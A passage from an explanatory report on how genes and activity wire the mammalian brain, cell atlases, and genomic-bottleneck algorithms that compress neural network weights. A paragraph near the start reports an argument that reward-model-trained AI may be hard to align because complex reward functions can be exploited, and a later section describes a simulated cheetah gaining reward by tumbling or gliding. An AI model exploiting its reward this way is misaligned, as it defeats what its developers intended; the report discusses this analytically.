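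Researchers also disagree about how the deep regions evolved. Chen and Macosko think natural selection keeps adding new cell types there, because each one can handle another situation without learning, and they cite evidence of recently evolved types in the midbrain. Yao and colleagues suggest that the deep regions are older and have changed little, while the cortex and other upper regions have diversified faster. Comparing whole-brain atlases of several species could test these views if the same clustering rules were used for each.

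Chen and Macosko extend their argument to AI. Engineers usually train a language model first and then adjust it with a reward model based on human judgements. Chen and Macosko suggest that such systems may be hard to align because they lack the many opposing drives that evolution built. But they point out that people satisfy their evolved drives with refined sugar, addictive drugs and social media. A complex reward function can evidently be exploited too, and they don't test whether adding more drives to an AI system would make it safer.

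### What an engineer can use now

A cell atlas lists the cell types in each brain region, their approximate proportions, and the transmitters, receptors and neuropeptides they probably use. This fills some of the gaps in a connectome. About 79% of the mouse cell clusters express at least one neuropeptide gene, and some peptides, such as oxytocin and the hunger signal AgRP, are strongly expressed in only one or a few clusters. Of the 39 dopamine clusters in the main midbrain group, 35 also express the genes needed to release glutamate, GABA or both, so a model that gave all dopamine neurons the same effect would probably be wrong.

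An engineer could copy the proportions of cell types in a cortical area, but nobody has shown that this would help an artificial network learn. Copying a reward function would require knowing what activates a cell and what its signal changes, and an atlas records neither.

Atlases are more immediately useful for choosing experiments. Langlieb and colleagues could distinguish 93% of cell types from all the others using a median of three genes per type. Experimenters could use these combinations to make only the chosen cells respond to light, then test what those cells do in a living animal.

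The same data suggest where to map wiring first. Langlieb and colleagues found some of the greatest cell-type diversity in the periaqueductal grey (a midbrain region involved in defensive behaviour and pain), the lateral hypothalamus, and the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis (which is closely linked to the amygdala). Many types there occupy small areas, so a block of tissue much smaller than a whole brain could include most cells of a type. The cells' long axons would still leave the block, so an engineer would need to follow them to the cortex or striatum to find out which learning circuits the cells train.

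## How genes and activity wire the mammalian cortex

An adult cell atlas lists the parts of a brain but does not show how they developed. The order in which they develop bears on the dispute over the cortex, because it separates features that exist before an animal has any experience from those that depend on experience. Developmental biologists have long had two competing accounts of how cortical areas form. In the protomap hypothesis, the stem cells that produce cortical neurons already differ from place to place, and the neurons inherit a map of the future areas. In the protocortex hypothesis, the cortex begins as a uniform sheet, and outside influences, mainly input from the thalamus, give each area its identity. Experiments at successive stages of development support parts of both.

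### Gradients lay out the areas

Early in a mouse's development, cells at the front of the future cortex release a protein called FGF8, which spreads backwards and becomes more dilute with distance. According to *The microRNA miR-21 Is a Mediator of FGF8 Action*, FGF8 makes stem cells produce more of one transcription factor, Sp8, and less of Emx2 and COUP-TFI, two others that promote the development of rear areas. These proteins form overlapping gradients, so a stem cell's mixture of them depends on its position.

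Researchers can move the areas by changing the gradients. *Sensory modality-specific wiring of thalamocortical circuits* (Guillamón-Vivancos, Aníbal-Martínez and colleagues, 2025) reviews many such experiments. Extra FGF8 enlarged the frontal areas and shrank the rear ones, and mice without Emx2 had larger areas at the front and side and smaller ones at the back. A second source of FGF8, placed at the back of the cortex, produced a partial second copy of the barrel field, the region of touch cortex where each cluster of neurons corresponds to one whisker. Fibres from the thalamus connected to both the copy and the original.

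The genes also control how the sizes of areas relate to one another. Zembrzycki, Stocker and colleagues (2015), in *Genetic mechanisms control the linear scaling*, raised Emx2 in some mice and lowered it in others. The primary visual cortex grew in some mice and shrank in others, and the higher visual areas changed in proportion.

None of these manipulations altered the sense organs, so they are strong evidence for a protomap. The early gene patterns also form without input from the thalamus. *The Developing, Aging Neocortex* cites mutant mice whose cortex receives no thalamic fibres and still has normal patterns of gene expression. But Guillamón-Vivancos and colleagues point out that mice of one such strain die at birth, so it is unknown how their cortex would have developed.

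### Position inherited from parent cells

Gradients of this kind work well only over roughly 50 to 100 cells, because diffusing molecules take about four times as long to spread twice as far. A growing brain is much larger than that, and axons have to cross most of it.

*A lineage-based model of scalable positional information in vertebrate brain development* (Kerstjens, Engert and colleagues, 2026), from Zador's group, argues that cells have a second source of positional information, which they inherit. When a cell divides, its daughters express genes much as it did and usually stay near each other, so cells with a recent common ancestor are both similar in gene expression and close together.

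An earlier version of the work, *Eigengene reveals invariant global spatial patterns across mouse and fish brain development* (Kerstjens, Engert and colleagues, 2025), describes a simple model:

daughter's expression = parent's expression + a random change.

Kerstjens and colleagues ran their simulation for 14 rounds of division, which gives 2¹⁴ or 16,384 cells, each with 1,000 genes. Two sister cells share 13 of the 14 random changes, so their expression should correlate at about 13/14, or 0.93. Cells whose lineages split at the first division share none, so their correlation should be about 0. The strongest pattern in the simulated tissue therefore separates the two halves descended from the first two daughter cells. Weaker patterns mark later divisions and smaller regions. Together the patterns act as an address, in which 14 yes-or-no answers identify one cell among 16,384.

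The team then looked for the strongest pattern in real brains. At each of eight ages in the mouse, from embryonic day 11.5 to adulthood, they found the weighted combination of 1,256 genes that varied most across the brain. The combination from day 11.5 divided the brain roughly into an upper and a lower part. Applying the same weights to the adult mouse gave a map that matched the embryo's with a squared correlation of 0.7. The match was 0.8 in a larval zebrafish, whose ancestors separated from the mouse's more than 400 million years ago. Individual genes changed far more than the pattern did over development, and any random set of about 50 genes was enough to recover most of the pattern. A model in which only neighbouring cells exchanged signals did not produce patterns that were both brain-wide and lasting.

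The work shows that inheritance could supply a brain-wide address, but nobody has shown that axons use it. *Constructive connectomics*, which applies the idea to wiring, suggests that a growing axon could follow the traces of early ancestors over long distances and those of recent ancestors close to its target. The idea also requires related cells to stay near each other, and some don't. *Lineage origin of spinal cord cell type diversity* (2026) traced the descendants of single stem cells in the mouse spinal cord and found that related neurons scattered widely and even crossed the midline. In the cortex, most inhibitory neurons migrate in from elsewhere, so their lineage would be a poor guide to where they end up. Kerstjens and colleagues present lineage as a complement to diffusion.

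An address of this kind is attractive to an engineer because it takes very little genetic information to specify. Cell division produces it without a separate instruction for each place.

### Layers form in order of birth

Mouse cortical neurons arise between about embryonic days 11 and 17. Each new group migrates outwards past the older ones, so the deepest layer forms first. Qian, Coleman and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial transcriptomics reveals human cortical layer and area specification*, studied layer formation in the human fetus by measuring the expression of 300 genes in about 16 million cells, and later added 2.6 million more. From the types of neuron present, they could identify layers 4 to 6 at 15 weeks of gestation and all six layers at 22 weeks. The layers look different under an ordinary microscope only at about 34 weeks, roughly three months later.

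Birth time also has longer-lasting effects. Bright, Kotlyarenko and colleagues (2025) found in mice that the stage of neuron production at which inhibitory neurons are born influences how they mature (*Temporal control of progenitor competence shapes maturation in GABAergic neuron development*).

The genes that control layering act largely independently of those that define areas. In the reeler mouse, a mutant whose cortical layers form in inverted order, most thalamic fibres still reach the correct area and keep their usual arrangement.

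### Axons follow chemical cues

In the 1940s the American neurobiologist Roger Sperry produced the classic evidence that axons follow chemical labels. He cut the optic nerves of newts and frogs and turned their eyes upside down. The nerves regrew and sight returned, but the animals behaved as if the world were inverted. A frog would strike downwards at a fly above it and never learned to correct the mistake. Each fibre had evidently grown back to its original place in the midbrain, although a different connection would have been more useful.

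Gradients of a few molecules can guide axons to many positions, whereas giving every cell its own label would take far too many genes. If axons carry graded amounts of a receptor and the target carries graded amounts of the molecule that receptor binds, each axon can settle at the position that suits its receptor level. Two crossed gradients with ten distinguishable levels each would mark 100 positions using two pairs of genes. Ephrins and their Eph receptors are among the best-studied molecules of this kind. In the touch system, one ephrin forms a gradient across the cortex, and its receptor forms a matching gradient in the thalamic nucleus that sends axons there.

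Thalamic axons grow towards the cortex through a corridor of migrating cells, which is marked by a protein on the cells' surfaces. In rodents the axons reach the subplate, a temporary layer beneath the cortex, around embryonic day 15. They wait there for a few days, forming working synapses, then enter the cortex shortly before birth and stop in layer 4. Most subplate neurons later die. When researchers prevented the cortex, including the subplate, from making a protein called Arid1a, thalamic axons went astray and the whisker map was disorganised. The map developed normally when subplate neurons could still make Arid1a.

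Adhesion molecules probably bias the last step, in which an axon forms synapses with some of the cells it meets. Thalamic nuclei and their target areas express matching sets of cadherins, one family of these molecules. Guillamón-Vivancos and colleagues consider the match suggestive but say nobody has confirmed that it determines which cells connect. In the human fetus, Qian and colleagues found that layer 4 neurons in the primary visual cortex switched on genes for adhesion and synapse formation at about 20 weeks, and that the area then had more synapses than its neighbour.

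Verhage and colleagues (2000) tested how much of this assembly needs communication across synapses by deleting the mouse gene for Munc18-1, a protein that neurons need to release transmitter. The embryos' brains formed normal-looking layers, fibre tracts and synapses without any transmitter release. The neurons then began to die, and the mice did not survive birth. The brain's large-scale structure can therefore form without synaptic signals, but its neurons need those signals to survive.

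Some early waves of activity in the thalamus may have continued in these mice, because the waves travel through gap junctions, which don't use transmitter. When other researchers blocked the sodium channels that neurons use to fire, thalamic axons grew to abnormal targets. Genes may be enough to build the main axon bundles, but some of the finer targeting needs electrical activity.

### Rerouting the eye to the auditory cortex

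Mriganka Sur and colleagues tested how a cortical area develops when it receives input from a different sense. They operated on newborn ferrets so that axons from the eye grew into the part of the thalamus that normally handles sound. That part still sent its fibres to the auditory cortex. Cells in the auditory cortex then responded to light, and some became selective for the angle of an edge or the direction of motion, as cells in the visual cortex are.

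The experiment supports the idea that the cortex is a general learner, because cortex that evolved to process sound developed some basic features of vision. But genes still determined the route from thalamus to cortex, and the researchers needed surgery to change which signals travelled along it. A similar change occurs naturally in blind mole rats, whose visual cortex responds to sound because auditory fibres reach the visual thalamus.

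Removing a sensory input leaves much of the cortex's layout in place. Mice that lose their eyes before birth have a smaller visual thalamus and visual cortex, and their touch areas expand, but fibres still run from the visual thalamus to the visual cortex.

### Activity before the eyes open

Sense organs and the thalamus produce activity long before they carry sensory information. In mice, waves of activity cross the thalamus from about embryonic day 14. Retinal waves, which spread across the light-sensitive sheet at the back of the eye, also begin before birth and continue until the eyes open at about 12 to 14 days of age.

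Waves can sharpen a map because they activate neighbouring cells at nearly the same moment and distant cells at different moments. If synapses strengthen when both cells are active, a target cell will keep inputs from one small patch of the retina and lose stray inputs from elsewhere. Chemical gradients give the map its orientation and rough layout, and the waves make it precise. Altering retinal waves in newborn mice made the map of the visual field in the cortex less exact, and disturbing thalamic waves in the embryo disrupted the map of the whiskers.

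The waves also affect which sense an area serves. Guillamón-Vivancos and colleagues found that touching a mouse embryo's whisker pad activates the visual cortex as well as the touch cortex. The signals pass through the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that also receives fibres from the eye. Once the first retinal waves arrive, the circuits there reorganise, and touch no longer activates the visual cortex. Blocking these waves, or removing the retina's fibres, delayed this separation of touch and vision.

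Activity also affects the size of cortical areas. Removing both eyes from an embryo made waves of activity more frequent in the touch part of the thalamus. Axons from this region then branched more, and the whisker area of the cortex grew. Such changes are possible only early in development. Depriving mouse embryos of whisker input at day 14 permanently rearranged the territories of the whisker map, but doing so at birth did not.

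The waves are a good example of an evolved training signal. The genome builds their generator, and the young visual system learns from patterns with the right local structure before it receives any images.

### The atlases of November 2025

In November 2025 the NIH-funded BRAIN Initiative Cell Atlas Network presented 12 studies of how cell types emerge in the brains of mice, humans and other mammals. One covered more than 770,000 cells from mouse visual cortex, spanning embryonic day 11.5 to postnatal day 56. The Allen Institute's taxonomy groups them into 148 clusters and 714 subclusters. New types kept appearing for weeks after birth. According to The Transmitter's *Constellation of studies charts brain development, offers ‘dramatic revision’*, they emerged in two peaks, when the eyes opened and at the start of the critical period.

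A study of 1.2 million cells found that inhibitory neurons in the hypothalamus and the septum, a region near the midline at the front of the brain, diversified before birth, on a different timetable from those in the cortex. This fits Byrnes's division, in which the hypothalamus is largely equipped before the animal needs it and the cortex keeps changing while the animal learns. The fit is only loose because some of the later changes in the cortex could be genetically timed, regardless of what the animal sees.

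Comparisons between species show how evolution changed these programs. Almost a third of the inhibitory cells in the human striatum make the neuropeptide tachykinin-3, and mice seemed to lack such cells. A study of 12 mammals found that mice have the same initial class of neuron, but in mice it suppresses tachykinin-3 and makes another protein. Evolution appears to have changed what an existing class does, which takes fewer new instructions than building a new one. Nature Asia's *Mapping the developing brain over time* (2025) adds that cell types emerge in overlapping waves rather than fixed stages.

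### What vision changes

A critical period is a window in which experience changes a circuit much more than it does later. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed that closing one eye of a young animal during this window permanently weakens that eye's influence on the visual cortex. In mice, vision shapes binocular circuits most strongly between about three and five weeks of age. *Spatial profiling of the interplay between cell type- and vision-dependent transcriptomic programs* reports that only a few neurons in the upper layers respond to both eyes when the eyes open. Their number rises over the next week, and their tuning then improves during the critical period, provided the animal can see.

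Rearing animals in darkness shows which changes need vision. *Astrocyte glucocorticoid receptor signalling restricts neuronal plasticity* compared normal and dark-reared mice at five ages between 7 and 35 days. Darkness changed gene expression widely in excitatory neurons, especially in the upper layers, and neurons responded most at days 21 and 35. Visual deprivation also changed the proportions of cell types in the upper layers, as the spatial study found. Those types form a continuum, so the "new types after birth" are partly cells moving along a range of states.

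Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2024) removed the eyes of four mice a day after birth and compared them at four weeks with four littermates. Their study, *Whole-cortex in situ sequencing reveals input-dependent area identity*, is one of the 12 in the atlas collection. They measured the activity of 104 genes in each cell, in slices that covered most of the forebrain. In normal mice, as in humans, cortical areas differ mainly in their mixture of cell types. The mixture in a small block of tissue was enough to identify its area correctly 69% of the time, compared with 8% for shuffled data.

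Blindness changed the proportions of 16 of the 70 cortical neuron types in the primary visual cortex, but it did not produce new types or eliminate old ones. The area came to resemble its neighbours more, though it was still clearly recognisable as visual cortex. A later analysis of the same brains, *Tissueformer*, used gene expression to predict the area's boundaries. The average predicted size was 7.1 square millimetres in the blinded mice and 9.0 in the controls, a reduction of about a fifth.

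Chen and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study of mice whose thalamic axons had been genetically removed. In those mice, the distinction between primary and higher visual areas disappeared. The physical arrival of the axons therefore seems to establish the primary area, and activity from the eyes sharpens it. The blinding experiment started too late to show what the area would be like without any activity from the eyes, because by the day after birth, thalamic axons had already reached the cortex and the first retinal waves had passed.

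The method is also cheap, at about $2,000 per brain, and imaging takes about 2.3 days. Researchers can therefore compare normal and deprived animals, which is not yet feasible with whole mouse connectomes, but the method doesn't show synapses.

### A general learner or a set of modules

The human fetal data show both mechanisms in one tissue. Qian and colleagues found that 22 of 49 subtypes of excitatory neuron became gradually more common towards the front or the back of the cortex, as expected from gradients in the stem cells. The border between the primary and secondary visual cortex, however, was abrupt. It was absent at 18 weeks and present at 20, long before birth. The stem cells and migrating neurons below showed no such border, so it must arise after neurons reach their final positions. Qian and colleagues suspect that thalamic fibres, which arrive as early as 12 to 14 weeks, help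 to create the border.

The areas of a newborn's cortex therefore already differ greatly, and many of these differences don't depend on experience of the world. The genome controls where areas lie, roughly how large they are, which cell types they can contain and which part of the thalamus supplies them. Input then influences an area's size, its mixture of cells and what its neurons respond to. Even an "input-driven" area is partly specified by the genome, which determines where its input comes from.

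These findings fit more easily with Byrnes's view than with a cortex full of ready-made modules. Byrnes already allows intricate architecture and detailed timing, and the ferret experiment suggests that the visual cortex's basic feature detectors don't depend on a circuit unique to that area. But the experiments concern sensory areas, while evolutionary psychologists mainly propose modules for abilities such as language or social reasoning, which no rewiring experiment has tested. The edge detectors that appeared in the auditory cortex also don't rule out innate wiring shared by all areas, because the whole cortex could start with connections suited to finding such features.

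### A schedule an engineer could copy

Much of the developmental program solves problems that don't arise in software, because a programmer can connect two units directly, without corridors, chemical trails or a waiting layer. The transferable parts are where the connections go and the order in which learning happens. The table lists possible counterparts for the mouse visual system.

| Age | Event in the mouse | Possible counterpart in a network |
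|---|---|---|
| Embryonic days 11–17 | Neurons form the cortical layers, deepest first | Set layer sizes and cell types |
| Embryonic day 15 to birth | Thalamic axons reach the cortex | Fix which input feeds each area |
| Before birth to day 12 | Retinal waves refine the map | Train on simple synthetic waves |
| Days 12–14 | Eyes open | Start training on real images |
| Days 21–35 | Critical period | Learn fast in this area, then slow down |

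Such a schedule would need only 111 numbers if each of the 37 cortical areas that Chen and colleagues compared had a start time, an end time and a peak learning speed. Finding the right numbers is hard because atlases record when cell types appear, which is only indirect evidence of how readily synapses change. Experimenters would have to measure that readiness separately in each area.

Developmental events also happen at different ages in different species. At 20 weeks of gestation, two marker genes in the human visual cortex already have the pattern that mice reach about four weeks after birth, when vision is shaping their circuits. An engineer would do better to copy the order of events and what triggers each one. In the visual cortex, a critical period can't start until inhibitory signalling has matured. A network could similarly adjust an area's learning speed according to the state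 of its units instead of on a fixed schedule.

Temporary structures may also be worth copying. Before thalamic axons form lasting synapses in layer 4, they connect to certain inhibitory cells in a deeper layer, which in turn connect to layer 4. This loop helps the permanent synapses form on time, and mice that fail to remove part of it explore their surroundings differently as adults. An engineer who copied only the adult connectome would miss the loop, because development has removed it by then.

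## Compressing a network through a genome

Much of a developing brain's wiring follows from short rules, and several groups have tried to write algorithms that work the same way. These algorithms store a compact set of instructions and generate an artificial network's weights from it, rather than storing the weights themselves. The idea draws heavily on Zador's 2019 argument that innate behaviour has to pass through a genomic bottleneck. Zador suspected that the bottleneck might help, because a genome with so little room has to hold general rules.

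### Why a good start pays

Zador, Koulakov and two co-workers turned the argument into an algorithm. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, first used a simple model to show why evolution would favour animals that are competent at birth. If *p*(*t*) is the chance that an animal is still alive at time *t*, then

*p*(*t* + 1) = *p*(*t*) × [1 − β(1 − *c*(*t*))].

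Here *c*(*t*) is the share of situations the animal handles correctly, and β is how dangerous its mistakes are. If β is 0.1, an animal that is right 94% of the time has a 0.6% chance of dying at each step, and one that is right 10% of the time has a 9% chance. After ten steps without improvement, 94% of the competent animals would be alive, compared with 39% of the others. The others do learn, but many die before they do. In the simulation, the competent animals took over the population within several dozen generations. Shuvaev and colleagues admit that the model does not explain why many mammals are helpless for so long after birth.

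### A small network that generates a large one

The algorithm uses two networks. The large one, the phenotype network, does the task. The small one, the genomic network, holds the instructions for wiring it. Each neuron in the large network has a label, a string of ones and zeros that loosely stands for the molecular tags on a real neuron's surface. To set a weight, the genomic network takes the labels of the two neurons and outputs one number:

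*w*ᵢⱼ = *g*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Here *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ are the two labels and *g* is the genomic network. The same *g* sets every weight in a layer. Shuvaev and colleagues trained the pair in rounds:

1. Train the large network briefly on its task. For recognising handwritten digits, this meant 10,000 images, a sixth of the training set.
2. Train the genomic network to predict the resulting weights from the labels.
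3. Generate a complete new set of weights from the genomic network, and start the next round with them.

After 500 rounds they tested the generated weights without further training. The genomic network has too few parameters to memorise the weights, so it can reproduce them well only if they follow a pattern. The rounds push the large network towards weights that both work and follow such a pattern.

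Deeper networks needed an extra step. In a nine-layer network, the weights generated by a randomly initialised genomic network let no signal through, so the nine-layer network could not be trained. The team therefore blended the generated weights with the trained ones. The trained share in round *n* was e^(−*n*/20), so it fell to 37% by round 20 and to less than 1% by round 100.

Step 2 can't happen in real evolution, because what an animal learns doesn't rewrite its genes. Shuvaev and colleagues defend this shortcut by pointing to the Baldwin effect, in which natural selection gradually makes a learned ability innate.

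### Counting the parameters

The digit network has 784 inputs (one per pixel), 800 hidden neurons and 10 outputs. Each hidden and output neuron also has a bias, a number that shifts how easily it responds.

784 × 800 + 800 × 10 + 810 = 636,010 parameters

The genomic network receives two ten-bit labels, so it has 20 inputs. These feed a layer of 30 units, then a layer of 10, then one output. Counting weights and biases:

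(20 × 30 + 30) + (30 × 10 + 10) + (10 + 1) = 951 parameters

One such network generates the weights into the hidden layer, another generates the weights out of it, and a third, with 61 parameters, generates the hidden neurons' biases. The 10 output biases stay as they are.

2 × 951 + 61 + 10 = 1,973 parameters

That is 322 times fewer, and the ratio grows with network size. Doubling the hidden layer would raise the large network to 1,272,010 parameters but the genome to only 2,038, because each hidden neuron's label would need one more bit, which adds 65 parameters. Labels for all 10 billion or so neurons of the human cortex would need 34 bits each. This arithmetic shows that a small genome could specify a large network, but not that the network would perform well.

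### How well the generated networks work at birth

The table shows accuracy before any learning, on images the networks had never seen. Random weights score 10% on both tasks.

| Task | Full network | Compression | Before learning | Full network, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 parameters | 322× | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 parameters | 1,038× | 79% | 98% |
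| Small colour photographs, ten categories | 1,369,738 parameters | 92× | 76% | 89% |
| Small colour photographs, ten categories | 1,369,738 parameters | 361× | 56% | 89% |

The method also worked for reinforcement learning. A network with 3.3 million parameters that plays the video game BeamRider was compressed about 3,500 times and kept nearly all its skill before any further training. A network that controls a simulated running cheetah has only 6,092 parameters. After it was compressed 4.9 times, the cheetah ran nearly as fast on its first attempt as it did after further training.

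These networks start with some skill, but they don't learn faster. On the photographs, a compressed network's learning curve matched a randomly initialised network's curve from partway through training, which Shuvaev and colleagues had not expected. On the digits, a control with shuffled weights started at chance but still learned much faster than an ordinary random network. Some of what the genome supplies there is therefore a good spread of weight sizes, which an engineer can set with a few numbers.

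Producing the genome also takes a lot of training. On the photographs it took 500 rounds of ten passes, or 5,000 passes through the training set. On the digits it took about 83 passes, while ordinary training reached 98% in about 20. The extra training could be worthwhile only if many networks reused the same genome, as many animals of one species do.

### Reusing a genome on a new task

Reuse requires the genome to hold something more general than the original task, and the results were mixed. A genome from the digit task made learning to recognise clothing slightly slower. Shuvaev and colleagues think the network had learned features specific to digits because digits are so simple.

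A genome learned from photographs did help with reading house numbers. Starting from the weights it generated cut training from about 20 passes through the data to about one. Copying all the original weights worked equally well but took roughly a hundred times as many parameters. When the team transferred only the first layer, the generated weights did better than the originals, reaching 50% accuracy in 3.2 passes instead of 4.8. Transferring only the last two layers was worse than starting from scratch. Early layers tend to detect edges and simple textures, which are useful in most images, while late layers are tied to the categories of the original task.

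The cheetah was the clearest case of compression removing unhelpful behaviour. When trained from random weights, it often collected its reward in odd ways, such as tumbling on its head or gliding on its back. The compressed networks only ran in the ordinary way. When the team raised gravity by 50%, both kinds of network did badly at first. The compressed ones recovered within several hundred attempts, but the uncompressed ones took much longer because they had to unlearn their odd movements. This was a single small simulation with four training runs, so it is only a hint that a small genome favours more robust solutions.

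Other versions of the algorithm come closer to biology. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a stochastic version, in which the genome encodes a range of likely values for each weight and each new network draws its own values. According to *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025), Stöckl, Lang and Maass used an evolutionary search to adjust the probabilities that one cell type connects to another nearby. The resulting networks of spiking neurons could control movement innately. A cell atlas and a connectome could in principle supply these connection probabilities, whereas nobody could determine the parameters of Shuvaev's genomic network by examining a brain.

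### Inferring the rules from a real connectome

The opposite approach starts from a real connectome and tries to recover the rules that built it. *A Genetic Model of the Connectome* (Barabási and Barabási, 2020) began from the hypothesis that the genes two neurons express determine whether they connect. *Constructing graphs from genetic encodings* gives a small example in which each neuron has a five-bit label, one bit per gene, and X means "either value". The rule "101XX connects to 110XX" connects each of four neurons (10100, 10101, 10110 and 10111) to each of four others, creating 16 connections. Listing those connections takes 160 bits, at ten bits per pair. The rule takes only about 16 bits, because it has ten positions with three possible values each.

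Such a rule produces a recognizable pattern in which every neuron in one group connects to every neuron in another. Barabási and Barabási found more large groups of this kind in the connectomes of three species than chance would produce, and the neurons within many of these groups had gene expression in common.

Kovács, Barabási and Barabási, in *Uncovering the genetic blueprint of the C. elegans nervous system* (2020), wrote the idea as a matrix equation:

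*B* = *X O X*ᵀ

*B* is the connectome, with a row and a column for each neuron. *X* records which neuron expresses which gene. *O* is the rule matrix, and its entry for genes *a* and *b* is the probability that a neuron expressing *a* connects to one expressing *b*. *X*ᵀ is *X* with its rows and columns exchanged. For each pair of neurons, the equation adds up the rules for every pair of genes in which the first neuron expresses one and the second expresses the other.

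They applied it to the worm's gap junctions, whose channels are made of proteins called innexins. This narrowed the search from about 20,000 genes to the 18 innexin genes with published expression data. They counted only pairs of neurons that touch, since a missing connection between distant cells isn't evidence about their genes. Among 185 neurons in the front of the worm, 5,592 pairs touch, and 601 of those have gap junctions.

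The method found 19 rules, five of which earlier experiments had already supported. Kovács and colleagues put the odds of recovering those five by chance at about 1 in 100,000. The other 14 are predictions. The 18 genes allow 171 possible pairings, and about four would pass the threshold by chance if the scores followed a normal distribution. Some of the predictions are easy to test. For instance, silencing either of two named genes should make two particular gap junctions disappear.

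The rules explain only a small part of the wiring. Qiao (2024), in *Deciphering the genetic code of neuronal type connectivity through bilinear modeling*, scored them at 0.643, which means they would rank a connected pair of neurons above an unconnected pair about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Qiao's own model, which finds a simplified version of the same rule matrix, scored 0.644. Both scores seem to measure how well the models reproduce the data they were fitted to, so predictions for new neurons could be worse. Missing data account for part of the problem. Every class of worm neuron forms gap junctions, yet about a third of the neurons had no recorded innexin.

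Qiao had more success with the mouse retina, using thousands of genes and modeling cell types instead of individual cells. The model's connections from bipolar cells to ganglion cells correlated at 0.83 with the real map, and it missed 9 of 115 connections. It then predicted the partners of ganglion cell types that nobody had yet identified in a wiring map. Researchers knew how ten of these types respond to light, and the predictions fitted those responses for eight of them.

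Genes also predict wiring between whole brain regions. According to Nagoya University's *Scientists show genes give neurons a ‘GPS’* (2026), a method called SPERRFY used the activity of 763 genes to predict which of 213 mouse brain regions connect, and scored 0.88 out of 1. Distance alone scored about 0.70, so genes add information, but much of the pattern comes from regions connecting to their neighbours. These findings are about architecture, the part of the prior that engineers find easiest to use.

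### Many rules fit one connectome

Even with perfect data, we could not tell which rules the genome uses. Suppose the same neurons always express genes 1 and 2, and these neurons all connect to one another. The wiring would be the same whether gene 1 attracts gene 1, gene 2 attracts gene 2, or each attracts the other. Kovács and colleagues prove that unless every gene's expression pattern is independent of the others, infinitely many rule matrices fit the same connectome equally well.

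They choose among them by preferring simple rules, minimising

‖*B* − *X O X*ᵀ‖² + α‖*O*‖²,

where the first term measures the misfit, the second adds up the squares of all the rule strengths, and α sets the balance. This gives one answer, but not necessarily the true one. In the two-gene example, the penalty would spread the weight evenly, at about 0.25 for each of the four entries in the matrix, even if only one of them had any biological effect.

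The risk of accidental matches grows with the number of genes. About 20,000 genes can form 1.3 trillion combinations of three, more than ten times the number of neurons in a human brain, so some combinations will match almost any wiring by chance. Kovács and colleagues avoided this by starting from genes already known to build gap junctions. The list of candidate genes is much longer for ordinary synapses. Experiments that change one gene and look for the predicted change in wiring can distinguish between rules that fit the connectome equally well.

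### Training the rules instead of the weights

The same equation can also be used to build artificial networks. In *Complex computation from developmental priors*, Barabási, Beynon and colleagues (2023) generated each layer's weights as *W* = *X*ᵢ *O X*ₒᵀ, where *X*ᵢ and *X*ₒ describe the genes of the input and output neurons. They trained the network by using gradient descent to change the genes and the rules *O*, rather than the weights directly.

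At first, a one-layer digit classifier with 7,840 weights reached its usual 93% accuracy with nine genes, but this took about 90% as many parameters because the method listed every neuron's genes separately. The next version placed the neurons on a grid and made each gene's expression a smooth bump, much like the gradients that lay out the cortex. Each gene then needs only three numbers per layer, two for the bump's centre and one for its width, however many neurons the layer has. This version passed 80% accuracy with less than 2% of the original parameters. With a hidden layer added, it passed 80% with about 0.025% of the larger network's parameters, or roughly 160 numbers.

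A less biological method was about as accurate as the gene bumps in the two-layer network for the same number of parameters, which weakens the evidence for developmental rules. It built the weights by mixing a limited set of random patterns, and training adjusted only the mixture. Recognizing digits may be easy enough that many kinds of compression work. On the ten-category photographs, a small convolutional network with gene bumps scored 52.5%, against 50.6% for a standard one with the same number of parameters. Both are far below the 89% that Shuvaev's uncompressed network reached.

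Another experiment tests learning more directly. The network had to tell apart five unfamiliar handwritten characters after one example of each and two training steps. An outer loop adjusted the genes and rules so that the generated weights would learn well from so little, without rewarding accuracy before training. An ordinary network trained this way reached 89.5% accuracy. The gene-based network reached 90.5% with a tenth of the parameters and 83.2% with a thousandth. The ordinary network peaked sooner but then overfitted, while the compressed networks did not overfit.

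This is the better match to Byrnes's picture of the cortex, in which evolution prepares a region to learn without giving it useful content. But the gain over the ordinary network is only one percentage point on a small benchmark.

### Newer systems and their size

Work from 2025 and 2026 has continued in both directions. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) built a memory network from copies of one small module. In one task the network reads a stream of ones and zeros and reports whether the last *N* digits contain an odd or even number of ones. Each increase in *N* adds another copy of the module. The copies share their internal wiring, but the connections between them have to differ, and a small genomic network generates each of these connections from the positions of the two neurons it joins and the module's number.

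With 80 neurons per module, training the connections between modules directly for *N* = 40 means adjusting 38 × 80 × 80, or about 243,000 weights, while the genomic network stays nearly the same size as *N* grows. Hamidi and colleagues describe this as greater learning efficiency, meaning the hardest task solved per trained parameter. That doesn't show that the network needed fewer examples or less computation, the reductions that would matter for copying evolution's work. When the modules were small, the networks it generated also withstood random damage to their weights better than directly trained ones.

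None of the systems described here demonstrates a gain in learning efficiency at scale. The largest has a few million weights, while modern language models have hundreds of billions or more. Shuvaev and colleagues also report good compression on larger image collections, but they measured the networks' performance at initialization and did not try to compete with the best systems of the time.

Other researchers are looking for compact programs in mouse data. *Decoding Cortical Microcircuits* (Liu, Li and Chen, 2025) introduced a generative model that aims to learn a low-dimensional blueprint from detailed maps of mouse cortex. CONGA (Connectome-Generating, AI-Generating Algorithm), a 2026 framework, searches for a developmental program whose outcome matches the mouse's wiring. The program is a neural cellular automaton, a grid of cells that each use the same small network to update their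 state from their neighbours' states. The researchers trained this network until the grid reproduced data from experiments that traced axons across the mouse brain. They then compared the cells' internal states with gene expression at the same places in real tissue.

The CONGA researchers' model beat a simple linear one only when they restricted its size. They take this as a sign that compact programs are closer to the biological one. It may also mean that a larger model overfits, since one mouse connectome is little data for inferring a whole program. Here too, many rules can fit the same outcome. The researchers propose such programs as a starting point for evolving AI architectures, and testing this would require measuring how well the grown networks learn.

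### Whose prior the genome holds

Shuvaev's genome contains what gradient descent learned from labelled images. The labels, rounds and narrow channel imitate evolution, but none of the parameters come from an animal. Barabási and colleagues' gene bumps are also invented, and training moved them to wherever they improved digit recognition. These methods could be a good way to store and reuse an engineer's own priors, but they do not transfer any results of evolution's search.

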